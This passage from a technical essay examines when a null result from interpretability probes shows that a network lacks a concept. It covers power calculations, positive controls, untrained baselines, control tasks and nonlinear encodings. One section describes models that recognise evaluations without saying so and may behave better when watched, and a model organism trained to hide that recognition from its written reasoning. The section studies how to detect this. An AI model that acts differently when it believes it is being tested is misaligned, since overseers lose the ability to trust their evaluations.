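| Training examples (d = 4,096) | Accuracy of the trained probe if the best linear probe reaches 84% | Accuracy of the best linear probe if the trained probe reaches 55% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 56% | 82% |
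| 500 | 63% | 73% |
| 50,000 | 83% | 58% |

Showing that a probe trained on 100 examples has accuracy below 55% rules out only encodings from which the best linear probe would get more than 82%. A larger test set would not lower that threshold. The network's later layers may still be using the concept, because the network has had far more training data than the probe from which to learn the right direction.

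One practical check is to retrain the probe on growing portions of the data. If accuracy is still rising with all the data in use, the null result is premature. A flat curve supports the null result better, though a weak encoding can also produce one until the dataset becomes very large.

### Positive controls

These calculations assume that noise is equally strong in all directions, but in real activations it is not. A positive control runs the same test on a network known to contain the concept, which measures the test's sensitivity without that assumption.

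The easiest version is to plant a concept in the activations. The researcher randomly divides the inputs into two groups, picks a random direction, then adds it to one group's activations and subtracts it from the other's. The researcher then runs the whole procedure as usual, from training the probe to the significance test. Over many repetitions, the share of planted concepts that the procedure finds is its sensitivity to concepts encoded in that way and at that strength. Repeating the procedure without planting anything gives the rate of false alarms. In the example above, with 100 training and 200 test examples, the procedure would find about half of the planted concepts. But the researcher chooses the form of the encoding, so success with planted directions is not evidence that the procedure would find concepts that the network encodes nonlinearly.

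Passing a positive control is not enough if the control is easier to detect than the real target. *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026) describes a search for a physiological effect in individual people that found nothing, even though the positive controls passed. Removing artefacts from the recordings made a known effect easier to detect but did not reveal the target effect. Only a power calculation showed that 30 trials per person were too few for the individual analysis to detect any plausible effect. The paper recommends basing such calculations on how the actual measurements vary and covary, because using a textbook effect size can make the estimated number of trials wrong by a factor of ten.

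Braun's method for detecting benchmark questions in a model's training data also looked better in simulations than on real networks. In simulations, it reached a power of 0.8 for differences of one to two accuracy points. On real networks, a correction that the method relies on varied more than the simulations had suggested, and allowing for this raised the p-value of the only significant result from 0.0075 to 0.0745. The method also found nothing in models that other researchers had deliberately trained on benchmark questions. It is hard to say whether this was a failure of the method, because nobody knew whether that training had left a trace in the models' activations. The models were therefore not proper positive controls.

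There is no such doubt with a network built by hand. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a working transformer. Each variable in the program gets a set of dimensions that nothing else in the network uses. One of the paper's programs calculates, at each position in a text, what fraction of the letters so far are "x". The compiled network has 14 dimensions, and 12 of them hold the input. The first layer marks in the 13th dimension whether the current letter is an "x". An attention head then averages these marks and writes the fraction to the 14th.

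This network provides a positive and a negative control for the same concept. A probe should find the fraction after the attention head. Before the head, each position's activations contain only the current letter and its place in the text, which give at most a rough idea of the fraction. The marker for "x" is less useful as a negative control because each letter has its own input dimension, so a linear probe could identify an "x" before the program has computed anything.

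Compiled networks are tidier than trained ones, and Lindner and colleagues say they are not necessarily realistic. To make the networks more realistic, they compressed the activations into fewer dimensions, which forced some variables to share them. The compressed networks dropped unneeded variables and stored less important ones in overlapping directions. It would be useful to know how often probes still find variables stored this way. Lindner and colleagues suggest testing probes on compiled models, but did not do so.

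*InterpBench* (2024) provides 86 trained transformers with known circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular computation. Researchers have so far used them to compare methods for finding circuits, and the paper leaves methods for finding individual features to future work. It argues that a method that fails on these networks will not give faithful results on the best language models. But a method could succeed on them and still fail on a larger, messier network.

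### Ten probes for evaluation awareness

Researchers now have a positive control in a large language model for some concepts in AI safety. Models often recognise that a prompt is part of an evaluation, and they may behave better when they do. Developers usually look for this recognition in the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but that test can become less sensitive from one model to the next. Donnelly and colleagues, whose experiment is described below, cite UK AI Security Institute results on two versions of Anthropic's Claude. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it mentioned them spontaneously only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

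In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained a model to signal in code when it recognizes an evaluation. A model organism is a model that researchers train to have a property so that they can study that property. The team trained Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 synthetic documents about a fictional family of models that put the sign "§" in their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training removed talk of evaluations and of the sign from the model's written reasoning but kept the sign in its answers. The sign then labels each prompt by whether the model treated it as an evaluation.

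The label works roughly as intended. When the system prompt told the model that it belonged to the fictional family, the model produced the sign on 99.7% of the exam questions in one benchmark and on 5.0% of the harmful requests in another. When the prompt also stated that this was an evaluation, the rate on harmful requests rose to 94.3%. When it instead stated that this was not an evaluation, the sign almost disappeared from every benchmark that the researchers tested this way. The label works poorly in tasks that required tools, where the sign appeared at most 6.3% of the time even when the model had been told of the evaluation.

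Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the sign with ten linear probes, all built from the original Qwen model so that they contained no information about the code's meaning. They computed four from the difference in average activations between prompts such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". They derived the other six from passages in which the original model had written that a question looked like a test. They applied the probes to the new model at eleven points between the start of the prompt and the early part of the answer, always before the sign appeared.

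The most informative point was just before the model began to reason, where the best probe had a median AUROC of 0.661 over four benchmarks (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). It reached 0.794 on real user conversations, but only 0.512 and 0.527 on two sets of prompts written to contain hints of an evaluation. It scored 0.850 on the fourth set, which consisted of reasoning puzzles, but this result is hard to interpret because the opening word of the puzzle prompts alone predicted the sign with an AUROC of 0.973.

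The researchers also scored twelve neutral directions in the same way. At the same point in the text, the 95th percentile of the neutral scores was 0.692, higher than the best probe's score. Of the 110 combinations of probe and position, 8 scored above the corresponding neutral 95th percentile, and about five or six would be expected to do so by chance.

Linear probes may still be able to detect this recognition. All ten came from the original model, and the later training may have changed how the network encodes evaluations. A probe trained on the new model's own activations, with the sign as its label, might do much better. There is also some evidence that the probes' directions were close to the right ones. Adding one of the ten to the activations raised the frequency of the sign on harmful requests from 5.0% to 40.8%, although the same direction was no better than chance at predicting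 the sign (median 0.485). If existing probes are transferred to a model that doesn't mention evaluations and they detect nothing, the model could still be recognising the evaluations.

### How far a null result should change one's mind

Bayes' rule turns a test's sensitivity into a degree of belief. Suppose that the concept is as likely to be present as absent before the test, and that the test gives a false alarm in 5% of the cases where the concept is absent. With sensitivity s, the probability of absence after a null result is

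P(absent | null) = 0.95 / (0.95 + 1 − s)

because a null result occurs with probability 0.95 if the concept is absent and 1 − s if it is present. With a sensitivity of 0.6 this gives 70%, and with 0.95 it gives 95%. The ten transferred probes were much weaker. If their scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.661 corresponds to a sensitivity of about 0.15 at 5% false alarms. A null result on a prompt then raises the probability that the model did not recognise an evaluation from 50% to only 53%.

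The customary standard of 80% power also leaves room for doubt. *VERITAS* (2026), which describes a system of AI agents for testing hypotheses about medical images, labels a hypothesis with a non-significant result "refuted" if the test had a power of at least 0.8 to detect the smallest effect of interest, and "underpowered" otherwise. This is a clear improvement on treating every non-significant result as a rejection. But if presence and absence were equally likely before the test, a null result at a power of 0.8 raises the probability of absence to only 83%.

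How much a null result shows also depends on how likely the concept was to be present before the probe was run. If a model's behaviour already suggests that it has the concept, a researcher might start with a probability of 90%. A null result at a sensitivity of 0.6 would lower that only to 79%, and even at a sensitivity of 0.95 the probability would still be 32%.

A second test can add as much evidence as the first, but only if it misses concepts for different reasons. After one null result at a sensitivity of 0.6, a null result from a second, independent test with the same sensitivity raises the probability of absence from 70% to 85%. If the second test misses 80% of the concepts that the first one missed, the probability rises only to 74%, and if it misses all of them, the probability stays at 70%.

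Yetman's position needs a qualification. If the probes differ in the factors that could make them fail, the failure of all of them is strong evidence that the network does not represent the concept. Ten linear probes that share a layer, a training set and a mistaken choice of labels tend to fail together. With the same effort, a researcher could learn more by trying new labels, more data, another layer and a nonlinear probe.

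The test's sensitivity is itself an estimate. A test that finds 19 of 20 planted concepts has an observed sensitivity of 95%, but the one-sided 95% lower bound is about 78%, which would reduce the probability of absence from 95% to about 81%. To show a sensitivity of at least 95% with the same confidence, the test would have to find 59 out of 59 planted concepts. The estimate would still apply only to concepts like the planted ones.

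Finally, the calculation needs to include all the results. *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) argues that leaving out null results can bias a conclusion when those results count as evidence of absence and are relevant to the theory. Someone who wants to show that a concept is absent may instead be tempted to dismiss the one probe that worked as a fluke. It may well be a fluke, because 20 independent tests, each with a 5% false positive rate, have a 64% chance of producing at least one success even if the concept is absent. Repeating the successful test on new data would help to show whether it was.

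## Comparing the network with an untrained one

A probe can succeed even if the network has not learned the concept, because the input usually determines the label before the network processes it. The relevant measure is how much better the probe does on the trained network than on an untrained copy.

### Why the information is almost always there

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, prove a strong version of this point. Let S be a sentence, R the activations that a network computes from it, and T a label such as the part of speech of one of its words. By the data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, processing cannot add information about T:

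I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S)

If the network never gives two different sentences the same activations, some function turns the activations back into the sentence. Applying that function is also processing, so I(T; S) ≤ I(T; R), and the two quantities are equal. The activations therefore carry exactly as much information about the label as the sentence does, whether or not the network is trained.

The assumption is mild because activations are real numbers, and the chance that two sentences produce exactly the same list of them is essentially zero. Computers round numbers, which Pimentel and colleagues ignore, but identical lists should still be rare when a layer has thousands of activations. The assumption does fail in some cases. If software converts all text to lower case before the network receives it, no probe can tell which words had capitals. In a left-to-right model, the activations at a word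 do not depend on the words after it, so sentences that differ only in those later words produce the same activations there.

Apart from such cases, "the information is absent" is false of any property that someone could work out from the input. But the proof doesn't show how hard it is to reverse the network's processing. A probe that reconstructed the sentence and then parsed it would need to contain a grammar. The claim "not decodable" names a kind of probe, so it is about *usable information*, the information about a label that a stated family of predictors can extract. Unlike information in the full sense, usable information can increase with processing.

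### How random weights help a linear probe

Restricting the probe to linear ones does not remove the problem, because random processing can also increase usable information. The colour of an Othello disc, for example, is the product of s (whose disc it is) and t (whose turn it is), so a linear probe cannot learn it from those two numbers alone. Suppose that s and t instead pass through three neurons, each of which adds up its weighted inputs and replaces a negative result with zero:

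h₁ = max(0, 2s + t), h₂ = max(0, s + 2t), h₃ = max(0, −s − t)

| s | t | Disc | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₁ + h₂ + 3h₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | black | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| +1 | −1 | white | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | +1 | white | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | black | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 |

A linear probe can now identify the colour every time by checking whether the last column exceeds 3.5. Randomly chosen weights would usually work too. If each neuron's pair of weights is equally likely to point in any direction, a linear probe can compute the colour exactly with probability 15/16 from three neurons and 255/256 from five.

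A theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965 gives the general pattern. Take n inputs, each described by d activations, with no accidental alignments among them. Of all the ways to divide the inputs into two classes, the share that some linear probe fits perfectly is

2^(1−n) × [ C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d) ]

where C(n−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n−1. For the four cases in the table and the two original numbers, this gives 14 of the 16 possible labellings, and the two exceptions are colour and its reverse. With three activations it gives all 16. A layer with 4,096 activations allows a perfect fit to any labelling of 4,097 inputs and to half of the labellings of 8,194, but to almost none of the labellings of 9,000.

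Cover's theorem concerns the probe's training examples. For the probe to succeed on new examples, the label must also vary with the input in some regular way, as colour does with s and t. Random weights help much less when the label depends on a long computation, which is presumably why even a two-layer probe could not decode colour from the untrained Othello-GPT.

### Untrained language encoders

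Researchers met this problem early in the history of probing. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) compared LSTMs trained on different tasks, such as translation and predicting the next word, and included an LSTM with random weights. LSTMs are an older kind of network that reads a sentence word by word. The probes had one hidden layer and predicted each word's part of speech and a more detailed tag (one of 1,327) for how the word combines with its neighbours.

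With all the labelled data, the untrained network was only 3 points behind the best trained one on part of speech and 8 points behind on the detailed tags. With 1% of the data, it fell below every trained network and even below a look-up table that gives each word its most common tag. The same cut in data lowered the best trained network's score by only 2 points on part of speech and 9 on the detailed tags.

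Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probes were recognising neighbouring words in the untrained activations and memorising which combinations went with which tags. That would require a lot of data. To check, they trained probes to identify a neighbouring word from the activations, and these probes did better on the untrained network than on any of the trained ones. A near-tie with an untrained network can therefore mean that the probing dataset was large enough for memorisation. Repeating the comparison with much less data is an easy way to test this.

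### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure memorisation directly. For part of speech, their method works as follows:

1. For every distinct word in the vocabulary, draw one of the 45 tags at random, with the real tags' frequencies as the probabilities.
2. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever its context. "Cat" might always be a preposition.
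3. Train the same kind of probe on these labels, from the same activations.
4. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real tags. The difference is the probe's *selectivity*.

The random tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and remembering its tag. High accuracy on this control task means the probe could have learned much of the real task the same way.

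Hewitt and Liang applied the method to ELMo, a language model with two LSTM layers, and to untrained LSTMs used in place of those layers. The accuracies below are in percent, and the random-tag figures in the last two rows are calculated from the published selectivities.

| Activations | Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, first layer | linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
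| ELMo, first layer | 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, first layer | small hidden layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| ELMo, second layer | linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Untrained | linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The first three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can also memorise nearly all the random ones. A harder task is to find the word that each word in a sentence depends on grammatically. The control rule for this task attaches each distinct word at random to itself, to the first word or to the last word of the sentence. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, a selectivity of −0.7. The simplest probe scored 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on the control. Dropout, a popular way to restrain probes by randomly switching off some of their inputs, did not reliably help.

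The last two rows are the most relevant to showing that a concept is absent. ELMo's second layer has almost the same accuracy as the untrained network (96.6% against 96.3%), but this does not establish that it learned nothing about parts of speech. Words are harder to recognise from the second layer, as its lower score on random tags shows, so Hewitt and Liang infer that the probe must be relying on something that training produced. This is plausible, though the probe could still memorise 65% of the random tags, so many words remained recognisable. The baseline is also partly trained, because the random LSTMs received ELMo's trained word vectors as input.

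Pimentel and colleagues object to the whole approach. They argue that if probing measures information, a representation that encodes a property is no different from a probe that learns the task from it. The best probe is then the most accurate, because it gives the tightest lower bound on the information. They also point out that the control task removes the ambiguity of real language, where "love" can be a noun or a verb, so the ideal solution to the control task is a look-up table with a guess for unknown words. Choosing probes by selectivity therefore favours those that memorise badly, although memorising words is a normal part of knowing a language.

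The objection holds against anyone who uses selectivity to measure information. But Pimentel and colleagues' own theorem implies that training doesn't change the amount of information, so a perfect probe would reveal nothing about what the network learned. They accept this, and recommend that researchers define and measure how easily a probe can extract the information. Control tasks are a crude step toward such a measure.

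The control task also does not measure the probe alone. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) ran it on the language model GPT-2 and on a copy with all its weights randomly reset. They used two ordinary probes and a third method, which keeps the network's weights fixed and trains a series of vectors, placed before the text, so that the network itself outputs the tag.

| Method | Real tags, trained | Real tags, random | Random tags, trained | Random tags, random |
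|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 89.56 | 38.84 | 48.75 | 35.76 |
| Probe with a hidden layer | 94.01 | 47.89 | 69.58 | 45.71 |
| Trained prompt | 94.28 | 13.14 | 74.48 | 7.66 |

The second half of each column heading refers to the network. If only the probe's capacity mattered, accuracy on the random tags would be the same for both networks, but it falls in every row. Which method is best also depends on the kind of control. The prompt has the lowest selectivity of the three on the trained network (19.80, against 40.81 for the linear probe), but it is the best method when judged by how little it achieves on a random network, where its 13.14% accuracy is barely above the 12.58% from always giving the most common tag. The second comparison seems more relevant to a claim about what the network learned in training.

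The untrained GPT-2 is also a far weaker baseline than the untrained LSTMs were. This may be partly because Hewitt and Liang kept the trained word vectors, and partly because Li, Cotterell and Sachan trained their probes for only one pass through the data. Because untrained baselines vary, a report that uses one should state which weights were random and how they were drawn.

### What a layer adds to a baseline

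Comparing the two networks' probe scores can hide differences in what the probes extract. Suppose that half the nouns in a test set form their plurals regularly and half irregularly. The untrained network's activations encode whether a noun is singular or plural only for the regular nouns, so a probe gets those right and guesses half of the others correctly, scoring 75%. The trained network's activations encode it only for the irregular nouns, so a probe on them also scores 75%. The scores are equal, even though training has added information about the irregular nouns.

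Conditional probing handles this case by giving the second probe the baseline as well. Let b be the baseline activations and h those of the trained layer. The layer's contribution is

gain = loss of the best probe on b − loss of the best probe on b and h together

In the example, the loss falls from 0.5 bits to almost zero, so the gain is about half a bit. If the chosen kind of probe can ignore h, the best probe on both inputs does at least as well as the best probe on b alone. A clearly negative estimate of the gain is therefore a sign that the probe on both inputs is overfitting or has trained badly.

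Pimentel and colleagues use a similar method. They define gain as the information in a network's activations minus the information in a simpler function of them, and prove that this equals the information that the activations add once the simpler function is known. They used fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context, as the simpler function and compared it with multilingual BERT in eleven languages. For part of speech, BERT gave higher estimates in only five languages, and its advantage in English was 0.16 bits out of 3.61. In Turkish the gain was −0.13 bits. A negative gain should be impossible, since BERT's activations determine the word and hence its fastText vector, but the probes could not learn to recover that vector from limited data. A probe that received both BERT's activations and the fastText vector would not have needed to recover it.

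The natural baseline for testing whether training taught a network a concept is an untrained copy's activations on the same inputs. By Cover's theorem, adding any new activations to this baseline, even random ones, can help a linear probe. Researchers should therefore compare the gain from adding the trained layer's activations with the gain from adding those of a second untrained copy with different random weights.

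### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Probes require the researcher to choose a concept in advance, but a sparse autoencoder requires no labels. Researchers train it to rewrite activations as sums of a few features from a large learned list, then inspect the list. The presence or absence of a feature for X in that list is not enough to establish whether the network learned X.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested the first of these inferences on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They trained sparse autoencoders on the original models and on several versions with random weights, then scored 100 features from each autoencoder. To score a feature, they had a language model read passages in which the feature was active, write an explanation of it, and then use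 the explanation to judge which marked words the feature had responded to.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores were near chance only in a control that gave every occurrence of a word a new random vector. The gap was wider in the smallest models. Heap and colleagues also cite earlier work that found clear differences in one-layer transformers and in networks trained on chess.

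Part of the explanation may be that random layers preserve the structure of their input. Suppose that a word's vector x is a sum of a few features, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the features' directions and most entries of z are zero. If there are more features than dimensions, their directions overlap, which is called superposition. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, a sum of the same few features in new directions. We can use an autoencoder to look for those features in Wx just as we could in x. In small simulations, Heap and colleagues found signs that random networks with nonlinear steps may even make activations sparser, but they leave open whether this matters more than the preserved structure.

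Features in the random networks tended to respond to one or a few words at every depth, whereas features in the trained networks became less tied to particular words in later layers. A feature that responded to false statements in many different wordings would therefore be much better evidence of learning than a feature for the word "lie", which would be unremarkable in a random network.

Researchers have since looked for measures that distinguish trained networks from untrained ones. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) confirms the high scores on a GPT-2 with random weights, but finds that the features do not reappear when the autoencoder is retrained from a different starting point. Reproducible features may therefore be useful evidence that a network has learned something, but a lack of them is weak evidence that it has not. In a trained molecule-generating network, described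 below, only 2.71% of the features from one run closely matched a feature from another (a cosine similarity above 0.5).

*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searches the activations directly for 175 features, without an autoencoder. The average score was 0.801 on the language model Qwen 3.5-4B and 0.608 on a random copy of it, where 0.5 is chance. No feature reached the paper's threshold of 0.75 in that random copy, but 11 did in a random copy of Mistral 7B, so even this test needs an untrained baseline for each network.

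Some of the apparent structure can also come from the autoencoder rather than the network. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a trained network but freezes parts of the autoencoder at random values. Probes that used the five most useful features from this autoencoder scored only 3% to 8% lower than probes that used a fully trained one. A probe's success with a few features is therefore weak evidence that the network represents them, and a feature may also be missing because of how the autoencoder divides up the network's activity.

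### When a tie counts as evidence

An untrained network can match a trained one even on the property that training rewarded. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2026) studied SynFlowNet, which builds molecules step by step. Its training rewarded drug-likeness, a standard score computed from a molecule's structure. They recorded the network's activations for 32,054 molecules and trained linear probes to predict eleven properties.

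Training the network added little to what probes could predict from it. Probes on the trained network explained 99.6% of the variance in molecular size and predicted drug-likeness moderately well (R² = 0.586, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average). With shuffled labels, the probes for yes-or-no properties fell to chance, so they had not simply memorised their training data. But probes on an untrained copy of the network reached an R² of 0.581 for drug-likeness, and training raised no property's score by more than 0.036. For size and weight, the untrained copy gave slightly better predictions.

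For these linear probes, the properties count as "not learned". But the network did learn something about drug-likeness in training, because the trained network generates molecules with high scores and the untrained one cannot. A S and colleagues conclude that their probes cannot detect what training accomplished. They used only one random initialisation, so the small gaps are somewhat uncertain, though the overall result probably isn't.

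Trained and untrained networks can also score about the same because training has opposing effects that cancel out. *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026) measured how well a linear decoder could reconstruct each layer's input from its output in image-recognition networks, comparing trained weights with random ones on the same inputs. In ResNet50 the average difference in R² was only −0.003. However, copying only the directions of the trained weights (their singular vectors) into a random layer raised the score by 0.035, while copying only their relative strengths lowered it by 0.021, and matching how often the trained neurons were active lowered it by 0.022.

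In 10 of the 13 networks, the trained layers on average preserved less of their input than random layers did, with the largest drop, 0.103, in AlexNet. The study concerns whole inputs, not particular concepts, but it suggests that an untrained network can be a hard baseline to beat. Training may discard details that the task does not need, while random weights pass them on. If a concept is less decodable after training, the network may have encountered it and learned to ignore it.

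These cases suggest how to test the claim that a network has not learned a concept. The claim is refuted if a probe decodes the concept clearly better from the trained network than from untrained copies, and this holds across several random initialisations. Decoding the concept above chance is not enough. If the probe does equally well on the trained and untrained networks, the result supports the claim only if the same probe, with the same amount of data, can detect something the network is known to have learned in training.

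For a language model, subject number could serve as that positive control. A trained model that reliably chooses "waves" after "the man with the children" has learned to track number, which an untrained model has not. Suppose a linear probe trained on 1,000 sentences decodes number much better from the trained model, just before the verb. If another concept is then decoded equally well from both models, at the same position and with the same number of sentences, that tie is some evidence that the trained model did not learn the concept. If the probe finds no difference for number either, the tie is uninformative. The comparison also requires the other concept to be about as easy to detect as number, and a concept such as deception may well be harder.

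## Searching for nonlinear and distributed encodings

Most of the comparisons with untrained networks used linear probes. If a linear probe decodes a concept equally badly from the trained and untrained networks, training may still have encoded the concept in a form that no linear probe can detect. A more flexible probe might find it, but it might also compute the concept itself. For example, if a network receives two numbers and multiplies them in a late layer, its early activations contain only the two numbers. A probe with a hidden layer can still learn to predict from those activations whether the product will be positive, which a linear probe cannot do because the answer is an XOR of the two signs. The flexible probe's success would not be evidence that the network had multiplied the numbers.

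A narrow family of probes misses some encodings, and a wide one detects concepts that the probe has computed but the network has not. Alignment maps, the functions that match activations to the variables of a proposed algorithm, have the same problem as wide probe families when they are unrestricted.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, made the dependence on the probe part of the definition of information. Choose a family V of predictors, such as all linear probes. The information about a label Y that this family can use in the activations h is

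I_V(h → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | h)

where H_V(Y) is the lowest average loss that any predictor in the family can achieve without the activations, and H_V(Y | h) is the lowest it can achieve with them. The family must include predictors that ignore the activations, so usable information is never negative.

If the concept is again the colour of an Othello disc, and the four combinations of owner and turn are equally common, the best loss without the activations is 1 bit. A linear probe that receives the owner and the turn also has a loss of 1 bit at best, so the usable information for linear probes is 0 bits. The three neurons that separated the colours gave a total of 6 for black discs and 1 for white ones. Subtracting 3.5 and multiplying by a constant k turns these totals into scores of 2.5k and −2.5k, with a loss of log₂(1 + e^(−2.5k)). That is 0.11 bits for k = 1 and less than 0.0001 bits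 for k = 4. Increasing k brings the loss as close to zero as we like, so the usable information for small networks with three hidden neurons is the full 1 bit.

If the family includes every possible predictor, usable information equals ordinary mutual information, which is almost always positive for anything someone could work out from the input. Xu and colleagues give the example of an intercepted message that has been encrypted. It carries as much information about the opponent's plans as the plain text, but an analyst who can only read ordinary language can use almost none of it until someone decrypts it. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies the same idea to activations, which may carry a lot of information about a label in a highly nonlinear form but offer little usable information.

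The definition leaves the choice of probe family open. If the question is what the network could do with a concept, a sensible family is about as powerful as the layers after the activations. If a probe with one hidden layer can extract a concept, a network with several layers remaining can probably extract it too. Failure to decode a concept with linear probes is therefore weak evidence that the network could not use it.

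Estimating usable information also takes data. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error for linear regression that does not depend on the number of activations. If the activations, the labels and the probe's weights all have length at most 1, then 10,000 examples are enough to estimate the usable information to within 0.315 nats with 90% probability (a nat is about 1.44 bits). But the usable information cannot exceed 0.5 nats in that setting, so an estimate of zero would rule out very little. Narrowing the error to 0.05 nats would take about 400,000 examples. The bound covers the worst case, and real estimates are probably more accurate.

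### Counting the effort of a probe

Two probes can be equally accurate even though one had to learn far more than the other. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this effort by treating the probe as a means of compression. A sender has the activations and the labels, a receiver has only the activations, and the sender has to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. Their online code works as follows:

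1. The sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels without any help from the activations, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels.
2. The sender and the receiver train identical probes on those labels.
3. The sender uses the probe's predictions to encode the next block. A label that the probe gave a probability of p costs −log₂ p bits.
4. Both retrain on everything sent so far and repeat the process with blocks of roughly doubling size.

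The total code length is small only if the probe becomes accurate after a few examples. Voita and Titov also use a variational code, which adds the number of bits needed to send the probe's weights and so penalises complicated probes directly.

They tested both codes on parts of speech in ELMo, using Hewitt and Liang's random tags as a control. On the word vectors below ELMo's first LSTM layer, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). The online code ranked the two more sensibly, taking 302 kilobits to encode the random tags and 173 to encode the real ones. The probe could memorise the random tags, but it needed many more examples to do so.

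Voita and Titov then compared ELMo with a version whose LSTM layers had random weights. At the first layer, the trained network identified parts of speech with 97.8% accuracy and an online code of 192 kilobits, compared with 95.7% and 294 kilobits for the random one. They regard the code as much better at telling the two networks apart. This seems to overstate its advantage a little, because a small difference in accuracy near 100% can mean a large relative difference in errors. The random network's error rate was almost twice as high (4.3% against 2.2%), while its code was only about 50% longer. The code is more valuable where accuracy gives the wrong ranking, as it did with the random tags.

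The two codes can also disagree. On coreference, the task of deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing, the online code at the second layer took 55 kilobits for the trained network and 65 for the random one, but the variational code took 56.8 and 54.3. Someone using only the variational code would have found no sign that training made this layer more informative about coreference.

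Both codes still require choosing a probe family. With linear probes and an XOR label, each label would take about 1 bit to send, no matter how many the sender had already transmitted.

### Accuracy against complexity

Researchers can avoid committing to one family of probes by plotting accuracy against probe complexity, with one curve for the trained network and one for an untrained network. Li and colleagues' results on Othello-GPT give two points on each curve. At each network's best layer, the trained network's accuracy was 6.3 percentage points higher with a linear probe and 23.7 points higher with a two-layer probe. If both curves had risen together, the more likely explanation would have been that the larger probe was computing the board from the moves itself.

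With a complex enough probe and enough data, the curves should eventually meet, because the activations of both networks normally carry the same information about the input. So if very powerful probes perform equally well on both networks, that is no evidence that training failed to teach the concept. The evidence that the concept was not learned is stronger if the curves stay together from a linear probe up to probes about as powerful as the rest of the network. Each point on the curves also needs a check that the probe had enough training data, since a large probe may score badly only because it has overfitted.

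### Days and months on a circle

Searches for concepts often assume that each concept has its own direction. The days of the week are a well-studied exception. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to look for exceptions in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They expected an autoencoder to spread a two-dimensional pattern over several features with similar directions, so they grouped features by direction, reconstructed the activations from one group at a time and inspected the results. In one group, the seven days lay around a circle in calendar order. The months formed a circle in another.

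The days of the week can be encoded on a circle by numbering them from Monday = 0 to Sunday = 6 and placing day k at the point (cos 2πk/7, sin 2πk/7). A linear probe that predicts k from this point can explain at most 66% of the variance in k, because Sunday and Monday are neighbours on the circle but six apart as numbers. No single direction reliably identifies every day. Tuesday and Sunday, for example, have the same first coordinate. A linear probe with two outputs, one for each coordinate, can recover the point and therefore the day. Engels and colleagues accordingly describe the circle as linear in that it lies in a plane, and nonlinear only in that one direction is not enough.

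The researchers tested whether models use the circle of weekdays with questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. When the researchers moved the early activations to another day's point on the circle and set everything else to its average, the answers shifted almost as much as when the whole layer was replaced. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 of the 49 correctly, so a network can have a circular code without being able to calculate with it.

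A circle can also seem to encode more than it does. Engels and colleagues found that "very late on Monday" moves the activations slightly towards Tuesday, and took this as evidence that the circle represents time continuously. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) repeated the test on Llama-3.1-8B with clock times. These moved the activations by at most 6.3° around the circle, about as far as phrases such as "very rainy" did, whereas neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Steering the activations halfway to a neighbouring day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large change along a direction outside the circle shifted it by 1.1 to 1.8 hours. Someone who looked for the time of day only on the circle might have wrongly concluded that the model does not represent it.

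### Codes that depend on magnitude

Linear methods can find a circle because it lies in a plane, but some codes do not give each item its own directions. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues trained GRU recurrent networks to repeat sequences of up to nine symbols. After the input ends, the network reproduces the sequence from one list of activations, so that list must encode every symbol.

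The researchers first looked for a separate set of directions for each position in the sequence. They exchanged the corresponding part of the activations between two sequences and checked whether the network then repeated the exchanged symbols. On the smallest networks this never worked:

| Number of activations | Sequences repeated correctly | Success of linear exchange | Success of magnitude-based edit |
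|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 95% | 0% | 83% |
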